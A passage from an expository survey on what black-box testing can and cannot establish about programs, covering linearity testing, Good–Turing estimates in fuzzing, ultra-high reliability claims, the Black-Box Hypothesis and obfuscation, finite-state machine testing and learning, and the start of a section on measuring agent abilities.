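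1. The estimates at each x mostly agree. Choose y and z at random. The equation f(y) + f(z) = f(y + z) fails with probability below 2/9, and so does f(x + y) + f(x + z) = f(y + z). Both therefore hold with probability above 5/9, and then y and z give the same estimate. If a share P of the estimates equals g(x), two random ones agree with probability P² + (1 − P)². This can exceed 5/9 only if P is above 2/3.
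2. The function g is linear. Fix x and y and choose z at random. By step 1, each of the equations g(x) = f(z) + f(x + z), g(y) = f(z) + f(y + z) and g(x + y) = f(x + z) + f(y + z) fails with probability below 1/3. Some z therefore satisfies all three. Adding the first two cancels f(z) and leaves g(x) + g(y) = g(x + y).
3. The function f is close to g. If f(x) differs from g(x), at least half of the estimates at x differ from f(x), and each of them corresponds to a failed round. The rejection probability is therefore at least half the distance between f and g.

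A more advanced proof raises the lower bound on the rejection probability to ε. *Linearity Testing in Characteristic Two*, by Bellare, Coppersmith and colleagues, studies the exact relationship between the rejection probability and ε. With ε = 1%, the 3/N rule gives 300 rounds, or 900 outputs, for 95% confidence. The number is the same for 64-bit strings, although ruling out even a single wrong output would require checking all 2⁶⁴ of them.

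Linearity also lets a user repair a slightly faulty program without seeing its code. Suppose that f differs from some linear function on 1% of strings, and the user needs the linear function's value at a particular string x, which may be one of the bad ones. The user chooses a random string r and computes f(x + r) + f(r). Each of the two strings is random, so the result is right with probability at least 98%. Taking the majority result of 11 such attempts reduces the chance of error to below 3 in 100 million. Blum and colleagues call this self-correcting. It turns a guarantee about the average input into a guarantee about every input, which sampling alone never provides. The method works only because the value of a linear function at one string follows from its values at others.

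Goldreich and colleagues apply property testing to graphs, which are networks of points with edges between some of them. One property is whether the points can be coloured with two colours so that no edge joins two points of the same colour. Their tester checks whether edges join selected pairs of points. The number of pairs it checks depends on ε, not on the size of the graph. If the tester rejects the graph, it also supplies a small piece that cannot be coloured this way, which proves that the whole graph lacks the property. Any deterministic procedure that decides this property exactly must examine a fixed fraction of all pairs in the worst case.

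Some graph properties are easy to check from a full description of the graph, but a property tester must still inspect a fixed fraction of all pairs of points to test for them. No tester for the colouring property or similar ones works under every test distribution. A tester that can't choose its queries and receives only random examples needs a number of examples that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of points.

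### Behaviour not yet seen

A program can also do things that the tester never thought to look for. The Good–Turing estimate measures how much of its behaviour the tests have not yet reached. The tester sorts the runs into kinds, for instance by the path each run takes through the program, and counts the kinds that have appeared exactly once. If there are f₁ of these after N tests, then

U ≈ f₁/N

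estimates the probability U that the next test shows a new kind.

The reason is that a test whose kind appeared only once would have shown something new if it had come last, and f₁/N is the share of such tests. The estimate is slightly too high on average, because a kind with probability q adds q(1 − q)ᴺ⁻¹ to the estimate's expected value but only q(1 − q)ᴺ to the expected value of U. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) traces the method to I. J. Good and Alan Turing's work on the Enigma cipher during the Second World War.

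*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied the estimate to software testing, borrowing from ecologists who use it to judge how many species a survey has missed. Its main example is fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of randomly altered inputs. Böhme ran the fuzzer AFL on libjpeg-turbo, a widely used library for reading images. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared exactly once, so an estimated one input in 142,000 would show a new path. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had appeared exactly once, and the estimate had fallen to one in 1.3 million. AFL's own display showed only the time since the last new path, and the estimate implied by that time changed by up to four orders of magnitude within seconds.

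No input had crashed the program. If the tester counts crashing and not crashing as different kinds, any input that can crash it belongs to a kind that has not appeared, so the probability of a crash is at most U. This bound is loose. For crashes alone, the 3/N rule gives a bound of about one in 42 million after the same 24 hours, which is about 30 times lower. The Good–Turing estimate is more useful for deciding whether to continue testing, because it shows how often the fuzzer is still reaching new parts of the program.

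Estimating *how many* kinds remain is much harder than estimating their total probability, since any number of extremely rare kinds could exist. Böhme uses a formula from ecology that adds f₁²/(2f₂) to the number of kinds found, where f₂ is the number that have appeared exactly twice. The estimated total was about 6,370 paths after 12 hours and about 5,200 after 24 hours. AFL had found 5,392 by the end of a week, so the first estimate was probably far too high and the second was certainly too low. Testers still rely on such formulas because, as *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) explains, no analysis of the code can determine which parts of a real program are reachable.

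The estimates apply only to inputs that the fuzzer can generate, and they assume that it keeps drawing from the same distribution. AFL's distribution changes during a campaign because it saves inputs that reached something new and modifies them further, which makes some paths more likely. According to *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025), Böhme and colleagues showed in 2021 that existing methods significantly underestimate the remaining risk for such fuzzers.

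Counting pieces of code instead of paths causes an error in the other direction. One rare input may reach 50 new statements, which adds 50 to f₁ although it is a single discovery. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2026) distinguishes the expected number of new pieces of code per input from the probability that an input reaches any new code. The probability can be much smaller, and the probability of finding a bug is smaller still. Their estimator had one-fifth of the Good–Turing estimate's median error. A tester who waited for the Good–Turing estimate to fall below a chosen threshold would spend seven times as long before stopping. In a comparison with actual bugs, the new estimator's error was one to two orders of magnitude lower. For independent draws, *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) also constructs estimators with less bias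 or a smaller average error than Good and Turing's.

A fuzzer's inputs rarely resemble what people do with a program. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) therefore applies the same formula to reports from beta testers. Ten bugs in an obscure menu may affect fewer people than one on the sign-in screen, and the number of reports about each bug reflects this. The developers need to record every encounter, because if they list each bug only once, the estimate is always 100%.

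The estimate is an upper bound only on average, although Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas call it a conservative upper bound. In their own simulation with 20 equally common bugs, the estimate from 25 reports was at least as high as the true value in only 53% of samples. With 100 reports, this rose to 89%. A developer with few reports would need to add a margin. Their claim that the method automatically covers bugs hidden behind other bugs holds for the version people tried, but repairing a bug changes the program. If 30% of users crash at sign-in, the repair lets them all reach code that nobody in their position has tested.

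*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) adapts the method to machine learning. The adapted version estimates how much of a system's use involves situations with fewer than some minimum number of examples in the data, rather than only situations with no examples.

### From tests to use

A large sample of tests can still be tiny compared with the number of uses. Suppose a program fails on one input in a million. The probability of seeing at least one failure in 10,000 tests is 1 − 0.999999^10,000, or about 1%. In a billion uses with inputs from the same distribution, we should expect 1,000 failures. If all 10,000 tests pass, the 3/N bound is correct, but it allows up to 300,000 failures in those billion uses. A tester would need about 3 million tests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

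Inputs in use usually follow a different distribution from those in the tests. If no input is more than c times as likely in use as in the tests, the failure rate in use is at most c times the rate in the tests. With c = 10, 3,000 tests without a failure support a bound of 1% instead of 0.1%. If some inputs in use can never occur in the tests, no such c exists, and the tests provide no information about those inputs.

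A tester who knows how often difficult conditions occur can run more tests in those conditions and weight the results by their frequency. Suppose one flight in 1,000 meets a severe storm. A random sample of 3,000 flights would include about three storms. If the tester instead runs 3,000 tests in storms and all of them pass, then with 95% confidence the failure rate in storms is below 0.1%, and storms cause less than one failure per million flights. This estimate depends on an accurate figure for how often storms occur, and the tester has to think of testing storms in the first place. It also fails if an attacker chooses the inputs, because the attacker will not choose them at random.

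### One failure in a billion hours

Some systems must be so reliable that no practical number of tests can show they are reliable enough. The best-known requirement, for civil airliners, is less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that at this rate, such a failure would still have a probability of about 0.1 in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. The risk is higher across the whole aircraft, which has many critical systems.

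If we treat each hour as a test, the 3/N rule requires 3 billion hours without failure, which is about 340,000 years for a single copy. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a stricter requirement, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets it fails on average once in 10 billion hours, so a tester would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

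Simulated copies cost much less than physical ones. A million of them running at normal speed would complete 3 billion hours in 125 days. But the result would then hold for the simulator's inputs. The simulator would have to produce, at roughly the right rate, events that happen once in a billion hours, and it is hard to see how anyone could check that it did.

Butler and Finelli do find an exception for systems that act rarely and that testers can test quickly. They assume that each test takes a tenth of a second:

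| How often the system receives an input | Expected time to the first failure in testing |
|---|---|
| 10 times a second | 1.14 million years |
| Once a minute | 1,900 years |
| Once an hour | 31.7 years |
| Once a day | 1.32 years |
| Once a month | 16 days |

A flight control system receives at least ten inputs a second, so the exception doesn't help there. An emergency shutdown system for a nuclear reactor is closer to the bottom of the table. Littlewood and Strigini report that British guidelines for safety-critical software in nuclear plants never let designers assume a failure probability lower than one in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 tests without a failure are enough to support that figure.

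Finding and repairing bugs during testing does not remove the difficulty, because the common bugs turn up first and each later one takes longer to find. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to the failure rate of a program, which had fallen to about 0.08% per input after six repairs. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs, and finding the last of these bugs would take 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

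Engineers have also had separate teams write several versions of a program and let the majority decide. Suppose that each of three versions fails on one input in a million. If the failures were independent, two versions would fail together on only about 3 inputs in a trillion. Testers could then measure each version's failure rate separately and calculate the rate of shared failures. But John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence predicts. Some inputs are harder than others, and different teams make mistakes on the same ones. Testing also cannot establish independence at the required level. Butler and Finelli describe versions that fail together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times more often than independence would imply. A tester who watched them for 100 years would most likely never see them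 fail together.

### What earlier evidence can add

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it, for example from building similar ones or proving parts of the design correct. Bayesian statistics combines this knowledge with test results. The tester uses a probability distribution, called the prior, to describe how plausible each failure rate is before testing, then updates it with the results.

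Littlewood and Strigini use a family of priors with two parameters, a and b, for a system that fails at an unknown constant rate. After t₀ hours without failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is

((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ.

A tester with no particular expectations can set a = 1 and b = 0, which treats all failure rates as equally plausible. The formula then becomes t₀/(t₀ + t). This equals one half when t = t₀, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000. For an even chance of surviving a further billion hours, the system must first run for a billion hours without failure.

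A stronger prior can shorten the test, but the conclusion then depends mostly on the prior. For example, a tester may want to conclude that the system has an even chance of surviving a million hours after it has run for 1,000 hours without a failure. One prior that allows this has a = 0.11 and b = 837.2. Under this prior, the system already had a 45.8% chance of surviving a million hours before the test began, and the test raised that chance by about four percentage points.

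One possible justification for so much initial confidence is the record of the method used to build the system. If the method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known, the probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes this is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that the next product falls short. The calculation assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini note that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity between programs. They conclude that combining several kinds of evidence helps, but not by the several orders of magnitude needed.

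Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015) use a different kind of prior for software simple enough to be "possibly perfect", meaning that it may never fail in its intended environment. This prior gives some probability to a failure rate of exactly zero. Suppose that a program has an even chance of being perfect and otherwise fails on one input in 1,000. After 3,000 clean tests, the probability that it is perfect is 95%. But if an imperfect version would fail on only one input in a million, the same tests raise the probability from 50% to just 50.1%. In both cases, the program is far more likely to run without failure over the long term than under the earlier priors, because a perfect program never fails, however often it is used.

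The initial probability of perfection still has to be estimated. In *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018) look for evidence in the operating records of earlier, similar systems. A proof that the code meets its specification could also provide evidence. However, Littlewood and Strigini warn that a proof can contain mistakes, and that it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may differ from the real ones.

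## Decidable properties that tests can hardly find

A random sample shows how often a program does something, but it is a poor way to find out whether the program ever does it, and it reveals very little about the program's text. Someone who reads the code may be able to determine both.

### Properties that leave no trace

Take program A, which returns the square of its input, and add a line:

```
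return n * n
open the safe
```

The program stops at the first line, so it never reaches the second. Its text is longer than program A's and contains an instruction that program A lacks. A procedure can check both facts by reading the two texts. Nobody can find either fact by testing, because the two programs give the same outputs in the same time on every input.

Suppose a tester has a sealed copy of one of the two programs and has to say which it is. The tests give the same results for both, so the tester names the longer program with the same probability, q, whichever one is inside. The answer is wrong with probability 1 − q if the copy is the longer program and q if it is the shorter one, and at least one of these is 50% or more. Running more tests reduces sampling error but not this error.

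Logicians call such additions padding. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* notes that, because of padding, infinitely many programs share any non-trivial behavioural property, so a decider cannot rely on looking programs up in a finite list.

Tests can sometimes show that a program is long. Suppose someone tosses a coin 10,000 times, and a sealed machine then reproduces all the results in order. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible series of tosses, but fewer than 2⁹⁹⁸⁰ programs are shorter than 9,980 bits. The chance that any of these programs produces the right series is below one in a million, so the machine's code, including its stored data, is almost certainly at least 9,980 bits long. But no test can show that a program is short, because it could always contain padding, so testers have to get an upper bound on its length from somewhere else. Hoyrup and Rojas found that such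 a bound is the only useful thing in the code of a total function.

### One input among 2ⁿ

Behavioural properties can also be hard to find by testing. One example is whether a function that takes n bits and returns one bit ever returns 1. If a tester has tried every input but one and seen only zeros, the function may still return 1 on the last input. So a tester who must never be wrong needs 2ⁿ tests in the worst case.

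Allowing the tester some errors hardly reduces the number of tests needed. Suppose the function returns 1 on a single input, chosen at random. A tester who tries q inputs finds that input with probability q/2ⁿ, and otherwise sees only zeros, just as with a function that never returns 1. To be right about each function two times out of three, the tester must find the input with probability at least 1/3, which takes at least 2ⁿ/3 tests.

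At a million tests a second, trying every n-bit input takes about one second for n = 20, 13 days for n = 40 and 585,000 years for n = 64. Impagliazzo, Kabanets and colleagues point out in *Does Looking Inside a Circuit Help?* (2017) that a quantum computer would need only about 2ⁿᐟ² queries. For n = 64 that is about 4 billion queries, which would take a little over an hour at the same speed. But the computer would have to run the function on many inputs in superposition, which an ordinary sealed machine does not allow.

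The *share* of inputs on which the function returns 1 is much easier to measure, because the number of tests needed does not depend on n. If 3,000 tests produce only zeros, the share is probably below 0.1%, though for n = 64 the function could still return 1 on as many as 18 quadrillion inputs.

The difference comes from how much can depend on a single output. The sensitivity of a property at a function f is the number of inputs where changing f's output on that input alone would change whether f has the property. For example, the property "returns 1 on some input" has sensitivity 2ⁿ at the function that always returns 0, because changing any one output would give the function the property. Its sensitivity is zero at any function that returns 1 on two or more inputs.

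High sensitivity at even one function makes testing expensive. Suppose a property has sensitivity s at f. For each of the s inputs, some other function differs from f only there and needs the opposite verdict. A tester who is right two times out of three must therefore try each of these inputs with probability at least 1/3 when testing f, which comes to an average of at least s/3 tests. Here are some examples:

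| Property of a function of n bits | Highest sensitivity | Tests needed for certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Returns the same on 00…0 and 11…1 | 2 | 2 |
| Returns 1 on some input | 2ⁿ | 2ⁿ |
| Returns 1 on an odd number of inputs | 2ⁿ | 2ⁿ |
| Returns 1 on more than half of all inputs | Just over half of 2ⁿ | 2ⁿ |

The property in the last row is hard to test, even though a sample estimates shares well, because when the true share is very close to a half, a single output can decide whether it is above or below. That output hardly matters for estimating the share, since changing it moves the share by only 1/2ⁿ.

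Impagliazzo and colleagues still listed as an open problem whether low sensitivity, in turn, always means that a property can be checked with few tests. Hao Huang proved in 2019 that it does, in the sense that the number of tests needed is at most a fixed power of the highest sensitivity.

### Whether the circuit helps

Now suppose that the tester also receives a circuit that computes the function. *A Casual Tour Around a Circuit Complexity Bound* (2011) observes that the search for a 1 then becomes circuit satisfiability (Circuit-SAT), the well-known problem of deciding whether a given circuit outputs 1 on some input. This is easy for the circuit with a stored password, but nobody has found a fast method for circuits in general or proved that none exists.

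"Fast" here means that the running time is at most some fixed power of the circuit's size. A fast method for Circuit-SAT exists if and only if P = NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve fast, and NP is the class of those whose proposed solutions it can check fast. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (3 December 2026) gives the example of an NP problem in which the task is to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. The post describes P versus NP as open. It also points out that even if P and NP differ, practical solvers could work well on the problems people care about, so a tester who receives a circuit should try one.

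*On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010) proposes a version of Rice's theorem for circuits. The theorem can't be carried over literally, because some non-trivial behavioural properties are easy to decide from a circuit. For example, anyone with the circuit can quickly check whether it outputs 0 on input 00…0, but they can do this by running the circuit without reading it. The paper therefore conjectures that if a fast randomised procedure can decide a behavioural property from a circuit, a fast randomised tester can decide it by only running the circuit. Later authors call this the Black-Box Hypothesis. The tester knows the number of input bits and an upper bound on the circuit's size, much as in Hoyrup and Rojas's theorem, but here both the reader and the tester must be fast.

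In effect, the hypothesis concerns only functions with small circuits. If a function's smallest circuit has about 2ⁿ gates, just reading it takes about as long as testing every input, and a tester who has done so can also build a circuit for the function and analyse it.

A proof of the hypothesis would also prove that P ≠ NP. If P = NP, a reader could solve Circuit-SAT fast, while a tester would still need about 2ⁿ tests, so the hypothesis would be false.

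### Programs that reveal more to a reader

One way to prove the hypothesis would be to build a perfect obfuscator, a tool that rewrites any circuit so that its text is no more useful than black-box access. A tester could then quickly decide any behavioural property that a reader of the circuit could, because the rewritten circuit would have the same property and its text would reveal nothing that testing would not. Barak and colleagues proved that no such obfuscator can work for all programs.

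Their proof uses programs that can examine program texts. Let α and β be two long secret strings, and let E be a program with two modes. In lock mode, E returns β if its input is α, and 0 otherwise. In check mode, E takes a program's text as input, runs the program on α for a limited time, and reports whether the result is β. Let E₀ be the same program except that its lock mode always returns 0.

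Someone who has any program that computes the same function as E can take the part that handles lock mode and submit its text to check mode, which reports a match. With a program for E₀, check mode reports no match. Rewriting the code does not prevent this, because the rewritten program still computes the same function. A tester without the code has no such text to submit and can only guess α or β. If these are random 100-bit strings, the tester has practically no chance of guessing correctly.

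The construction is more complicated for circuits, because a circuit accepts inputs of one fixed length, which may be too short to hold a description of the circuit itself. Barak and colleagues have check mode simulate the other circuit one gate at a time and encrypt the intermediate values. The encryption requires a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse.

If one-way functions exist, these circuits refute a stronger form of the hypothesis, the promise version, in which the reader only has to be right about circuits from some chosen family, such as those that compute the functions just described. They don't refute the original hypothesis, because it concerns readers that are right about every circuit, and nobody knows a fast way to tell whether an arbitrary circuit belongs to this family.

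Both forms of the hypothesis would also be false if a fast randomised method could solve every problem in NP, because Circuit-SAT would then be a counterexample. Together with the condition about one-way functions, this means that the promise version can be true only if some problems in NP are hard but one-way functions do not exist.

### What a counterexample would give

Impagliazzo and colleagues show that refuting the original hypothesis may also be hard. They start from a counterexample, a property that can be decided quickly by reading the code but not by testing, and turn the code-reading procedure into a method for solving Circuit-SAT.

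Suppose, for example, that a fast procedure can tell from any circuit whether it outputs 1 on an odd number of inputs. To find out whether a circuit C ever outputs 1, we can proceed as follows:

1. Use a method that Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani published in 1986 to turn C into a list of n new circuits. If C never outputs 1, neither do they. If C does, then with probability at least 1/2, at least one of them outputs 1 on exactly one input.
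2. Run the procedure on each new circuit. If it answers "odd" for any of them, that circuit outputs 1 somewhere, and so does C.
3. Repeat with new random choices. If C outputs 1 somewhere, 20 repetitions all miss it with a probability below one in a million.

The same idea works for other properties with high sensitivity. If the property has sensitivity s at a function f that has a small circuit, we can combine that circuit with one of the new circuits so that f's output changes wherever the new circuit outputs 1. If the new circuit outputs 1 on exactly one input, and we shift that input to a random place, it lands on one of the s sensitive inputs with probability s/2ⁿ. When it does, the procedure's verdict changes, which shows that C outputs 1 somewhere.

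For every nontrivial symmetric property, meaning one that depends only on *how many* inputs give a 1, there is a function with a small circuit and a sensitivity of at least half of 2ⁿ. Since the property is nontrivial, there is some number k for which functions with k − 1 ones and functions with k ones get different verdicts. If k is at least half of 2ⁿ, we can use a function with k ones, because removing any one of them changes the verdict. Otherwise we can use a function with k − 1 ones, because adding a 1 in any remaining place changes the verdict. In both cases, we can choose the function that returns 1 on exactly the inputs below a certain number, which has a small circuit.

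So a symmetric counterexample would give small circuits that solve Circuit-SAT. These circuits might be hard to find, since each n needs its own value of k, but most researchers would be surprised if they existed. *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem* describes a related result. Deciding from a circuit's description whether it outputs 1 on exactly five inputs is at least as hard as deciding whether a circuit never outputs 1. The same holds if the number of such inputs must come from any other finite list.

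For properties that are not symmetric, the result is weaker. If the sensitivity grows exponentially with n at some function with a fairly small circuit, Impagliazzo and colleagues obtain a method for Circuit-SAT whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential in n. By Huang's theorem, any property that requires many tests is highly sensitive at some function, but that function may have only very large circuits, so the theorem does not remove the condition on circuit size.

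### Where the hypothesis stands

*Black-Box Hypotheses and Lower Bounds* (Chapman and Williams, 2021) called the hypothesis a major open problem. It is still unproved, since a proof would settle P versus NP, which remains open. Nobody seems to have refuted it either.

One reason to expect a refutation to be hard has weakened. The method for Circuit-SAT that Impagliazzo and colleagues derive from a non-symmetric counterexample would contradict a version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, any algorithm for 3-SAT, a restricted form of circuit satisfiability, needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case for n variables and some fixed c above zero. According to *A Casual Tour Around a Circuit Complexity Bound*, most researchers believed the hypothesis in 2011. In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026)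 reports that the company's model found the core algorithm without human input. In OpenAI's version, described in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the exponent grows like n · log log n / √(log n), which is slower than any fixed multiple of n.

The new algorithms are still far too slow to refute the Black-Box Hypothesis. They also don't help with all the circuits in the theorem, because the usual way to turn a circuit into a 3-SAT formula adds a variable for each gate. For a circuit with n² gates, the new bound is therefore worse than trying all 2ⁿ inputs. But for circuits with at most, say, ten gates per input bit, a reader looking for a 1 is provably faster than any tester once n is large enough.

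Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is just an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes every formula that could fit in a computer.

The hypothesis can be true only if P ≠ NP. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) reports that he lowered his probability that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the refutation, then raised it to 96% when AI models proved a related conjecture about algebraic circuits.

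For some restricted kinds of machine, we already know whether reading the code helps. A read-once branching program is a flow chart that checks each input bit at most once on any path. A reader can quickly find out whether it ever outputs 1 by looking for a path from the start to a 1, while a tester needs about 2ⁿ tests for n input bits. Reading adds little for formulas that use only "and" and "or" and contain each input bit at most once, since Impagliazzo and colleagues cite a method that reconstructs the whole formula from about n² tests.

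Chapman and Williams instead limit the reader. They prove, for example, that a reader that is itself a circuit with a fixed number of layers and a reasonable size cannot decide any non-trivial behavioural property of an arbitrary circuit from its description. The proof resembles that of Rice's theorem. It starts with a function g that is too hard for such a reader, a circuit that has the property and one that lacks it. For any input y, one can write a circuit that first computes g(y) and then behaves like one of the two circuits, depending on the result. A reader that could decide the property could therefore compute g(y). This confirms the hypothesis for such weak readers, but only because they cannot even compute an arbitrary circuit's output on a single given input.

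### Machines with memory

A lift or a vending machine can respond differently to the same input at different times, because its response also depends on earlier inputs. The sealed machines Moore described in 1956 work this way. They have finitely many states, and the current state and the next input together determine the output and the next state.

Moore proved that no finite experiment can distinguish a machine from all others. Suppose a tester has run a machine many times, restarting it before each run, and the longest run had 1,000 inputs. Another machine could count the inputs since the last restart, behave identically for the first 1,000, and then behave differently at input 1,001. It needs about 1,000 times as many states, but the tester can't rule it out from the recorded runs. The same argument applies to any longer experiment, using a larger machine.

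Even a tester who knows all of a machine's rules may be unable to find out which state it is in. Moore gave an example, and here is a smaller one with three states and two buttons:

| State | Button a | Button b |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | shows 0, enters state 1 | shows 1, enters state 1 |
| 2 | shows 0, enters state 1 | shows 0, enters state 3 |
| 3 | shows 1, enters state 3 | shows 0, enters state 3 |

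Suppose the machine starts in state 2. If the tester presses a, the machine shows 0 and enters state 1. It would have done the same from state 1, so no later test can tell which of the two states it started in. Pressing b instead makes states 2 and 3 indistinguishable in the same way. With two copies in the same state, the tester can press a on one and b on the other. If both show 0, both started in state 2. With a single copy, reading the code does not help, because it gives the machine's rules but not its current state.

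### A lock with seven states

In a machine with memory, a simple fact can also show up only after a long series of inputs. A keypad lock with the code 402917, for example, has seven states, one for each number of correct digits entered so far, from zero to six. A correct digit moves it to the next state, and a wrong one sends it back to the start. It shows "closed" after every digit until someone completes the code, then "open" until someone resets it.

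The lock's rule table has only 70 entries, one for each state and digit, and anyone who reads it can find the code in a minute. A tester who cannot see the table has to try codes, resetting the lock before each attempt, and may need a million attempts. Failed attempts give no hints, because the lock shows "closed" whether or not the first five digits were right. Until the tester enters the correct code, the lock behaves exactly like a one-state machine that never opens.

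A tester who knows that the lock has seven states still has to do this search. Each additional digit adds one state and multiplies the number of possible codes by ten, so a lock with 13 states may require a trillion attempts.

But the bound makes the search finite. If two machines with at most seven states behave differently, some sequence of at most 13 digits shows it. The two machines have at most 14 states between them, and we can group the states that no sequence of a given length can tell apart. At length zero, all the states are in one group. With each extra digit, either some group splits or the groups never change again. There can be at most 14 groups, so the splitting ends after at most 13 digits. A tester who tried all 10 trillion sequences of 13 digits would therefore know how the lock responds to every sequence, however long.

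### Checking a machine against its design

Manufacturers usually know what a machine is supposed to do and want to check that a particular copy does it. M. P. Vasilevskii in 1973 and Tsun Chow in 1978 published a method for checking this with far fewer tests. The tester has the design and a sealed copy with a reliable reset button, and assumes that the copy has at most a certain number of states.

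For the lock, each test starts with a reset and then has up to three parts:

1. Enter the digits that lead to one of the seven states, and then one more digit. There are 70 ways to do this, plus the option of entering nothing.
2. If the copy may have extra states, enter any sequence of digits that is no longer than the number of extra states.
3. Enter one of the six endings 7, 17, 917, 2917, 02917 and 402917. The responses to these endings identify the state, since the ending 917, for example, opens the lock after three correct digits but not after two.

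If the copy has no extra states, this takes at most 71 × 6 = 426 tests, which together *prove* that the copy opens for the right code and no other. The endings show that the copy has at least seven different states. If it has exactly seven, each must match one state of the design, and the tests have tried all ten digits in each.

An extra state could lie one digit beyond the reach of these tests, so the tester has to insert every possible digit before the ending. Each extra state therefore multiplies the number of tests by about ten, the number of possible inputs. For example, a copy that also opens for a second, secret code may have up to five extra states, one for each number of correct digits entered, from one to five.

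| Most states the copy may have | Tests needed, at most | Time at a million tests a second |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 426 | Less than a thousandth of a second |
| 8 (3 bits of memory) | 4,686 | 5 thousandths of a second |
| 12 (enough for a second code) | 47 million | 47 seconds |
| 16 (4 bits of memory) | 473 billion | 5.5 days |
| 32 (5 bits of memory) | 4.7 × 10²⁷ | 150 trillion years |

A better method could avoid some of these tests but not the exponential growth, because the extra states could form a lock that hides a fault behind a secret input sequence. A machine with m bits of memory can have 2ᵐ states, so each additional bit doubles the number of states the tester has to consider. The tester also has to get the bound on the number of states from outside the tests, for example from the designer or by inspecting the chip.

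### Learning a machine from outside

In 1987, Dana Angluin considered how to reconstruct a machine without seeing its design. Angluin's learner can either run the machine on any sequence of inputs or propose a complete rule table to a teacher. The teacher then confirms the table or supplies a counterexample, an input sequence on which the machine and the table differ.

The learner treats two starting sequences as leading to the same state until it finds an ending that produces different responses when added to each. At first, every short sequence of digits it tries on the lock produces only "closed", so it proposes a one-state machine that never opens. The teacher replies with a counterexample such as 402917. The learner runs parts of this sequence and finds that 17 opens the lock after 4029 but not after 402, so these must lead to different states. It discovers all seven states this way,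 tries each digit in each of them, and completes the table after a few hundred runs.

For a machine with n states, the learner needs at most n proposals, because every counterexample leads to at least one new state. The number of runs grows at most polynomially with the number of states, the number of different inputs and the length of the longest counterexample. No learner could achieve this bound from runs alone, because on a lock it would first have to find the code.

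A real tester rarely has such a teacher. If the tester knows an upper bound on the number of states, the Vasilevskii–Chow tests can take the teacher's place, but they require the number of tests shown in the table. Angluin also suggested comparing the proposed table with the machine on random sequences, which takes far fewer tests. The learner uses any sequence on which they disagree as the counterexample, and stops if they agree on all of them.

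To have a 95% chance of ending with a table that is wrong on at most 1% of sequences from the test distribution, the learner needs to test its first proposed table on 369 random sequences and each later table on about 69 more than the one before. The number rises because each proposal is another chance to accept a bad table by luck.

If the tester draws six-digit codes at random, the 369 sequences have only about one chance in 2,700 of including the right one. The learner will almost certainly stop at its first proposal, the machine that never opens. That machine easily meets the requirement, since it is wrong on only one code in a million, but it is useless as a description of a lock. If the tester instead draws sequences from a record of what the lock's owners typed, the first one will probably open the lock, and the learner can then work out the whole table.

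## Measuring the abilities of an unknown agent

An agent is a machine that repeatedly observes and chooses an action, which affects what it observes next. Whether a circuit ever outputs 1 is a yes-or-no question, but an agent's abilities, such as finding its way through a maze, come in degrees. The tester therefore has to measure how much of an ability an agent has, often without knowing what kind of agent it is.

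Hernández-Orallo and colleagues call the study of this problem universal psychometrics, after psychometrics, the branch of psychology that measures human abilities. In *Towards Universal Psychometrics*, Hernández-Orallo (2012) defines a subject as any interactive system that could physically exist and has limited resources. A task is another interactive system, which also gives scores, and an ability corresponds to a class of tasks. A task's difficulty follows from the task itself, not from how many people fail it.

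Hernández-Orallo favours measuring abilities over deducing them from code because many systems are too complex to analyse in practice. For simpler machines, reading the code can still be the better choice. The chapter *Universal Tests* in *The Measure of All Minds* (2017) notes that a test for every kind of subject would be very inefficient for a machine whose workings we can already describe.

### Ability and performance

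An agent can perform poorly because of how it is tested, even if it has the ability being measured. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *On the universality of cognitive tests*, give the example of Kate Allatt, whom people assumed to be in a vegetative state until they realised that she could spell out words by blinking. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo therefore want a universal test to keep the task the same and adapt the interface to each subject, without adding or hiding any information about the task. The agent's score is then its best result over many interfaces and speeds. A tester can try only some of these, so the best result so far is a lower bound on that score. Repeated poor performances therefore cannot rule out an ability, which a single good performance would establish if it were not due to luck.

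The tester also has to combine the results of different tasks. Hernández-Orallo gives three options: the worst result, the best, and the average

Φ = Σ p(m) · R(m),

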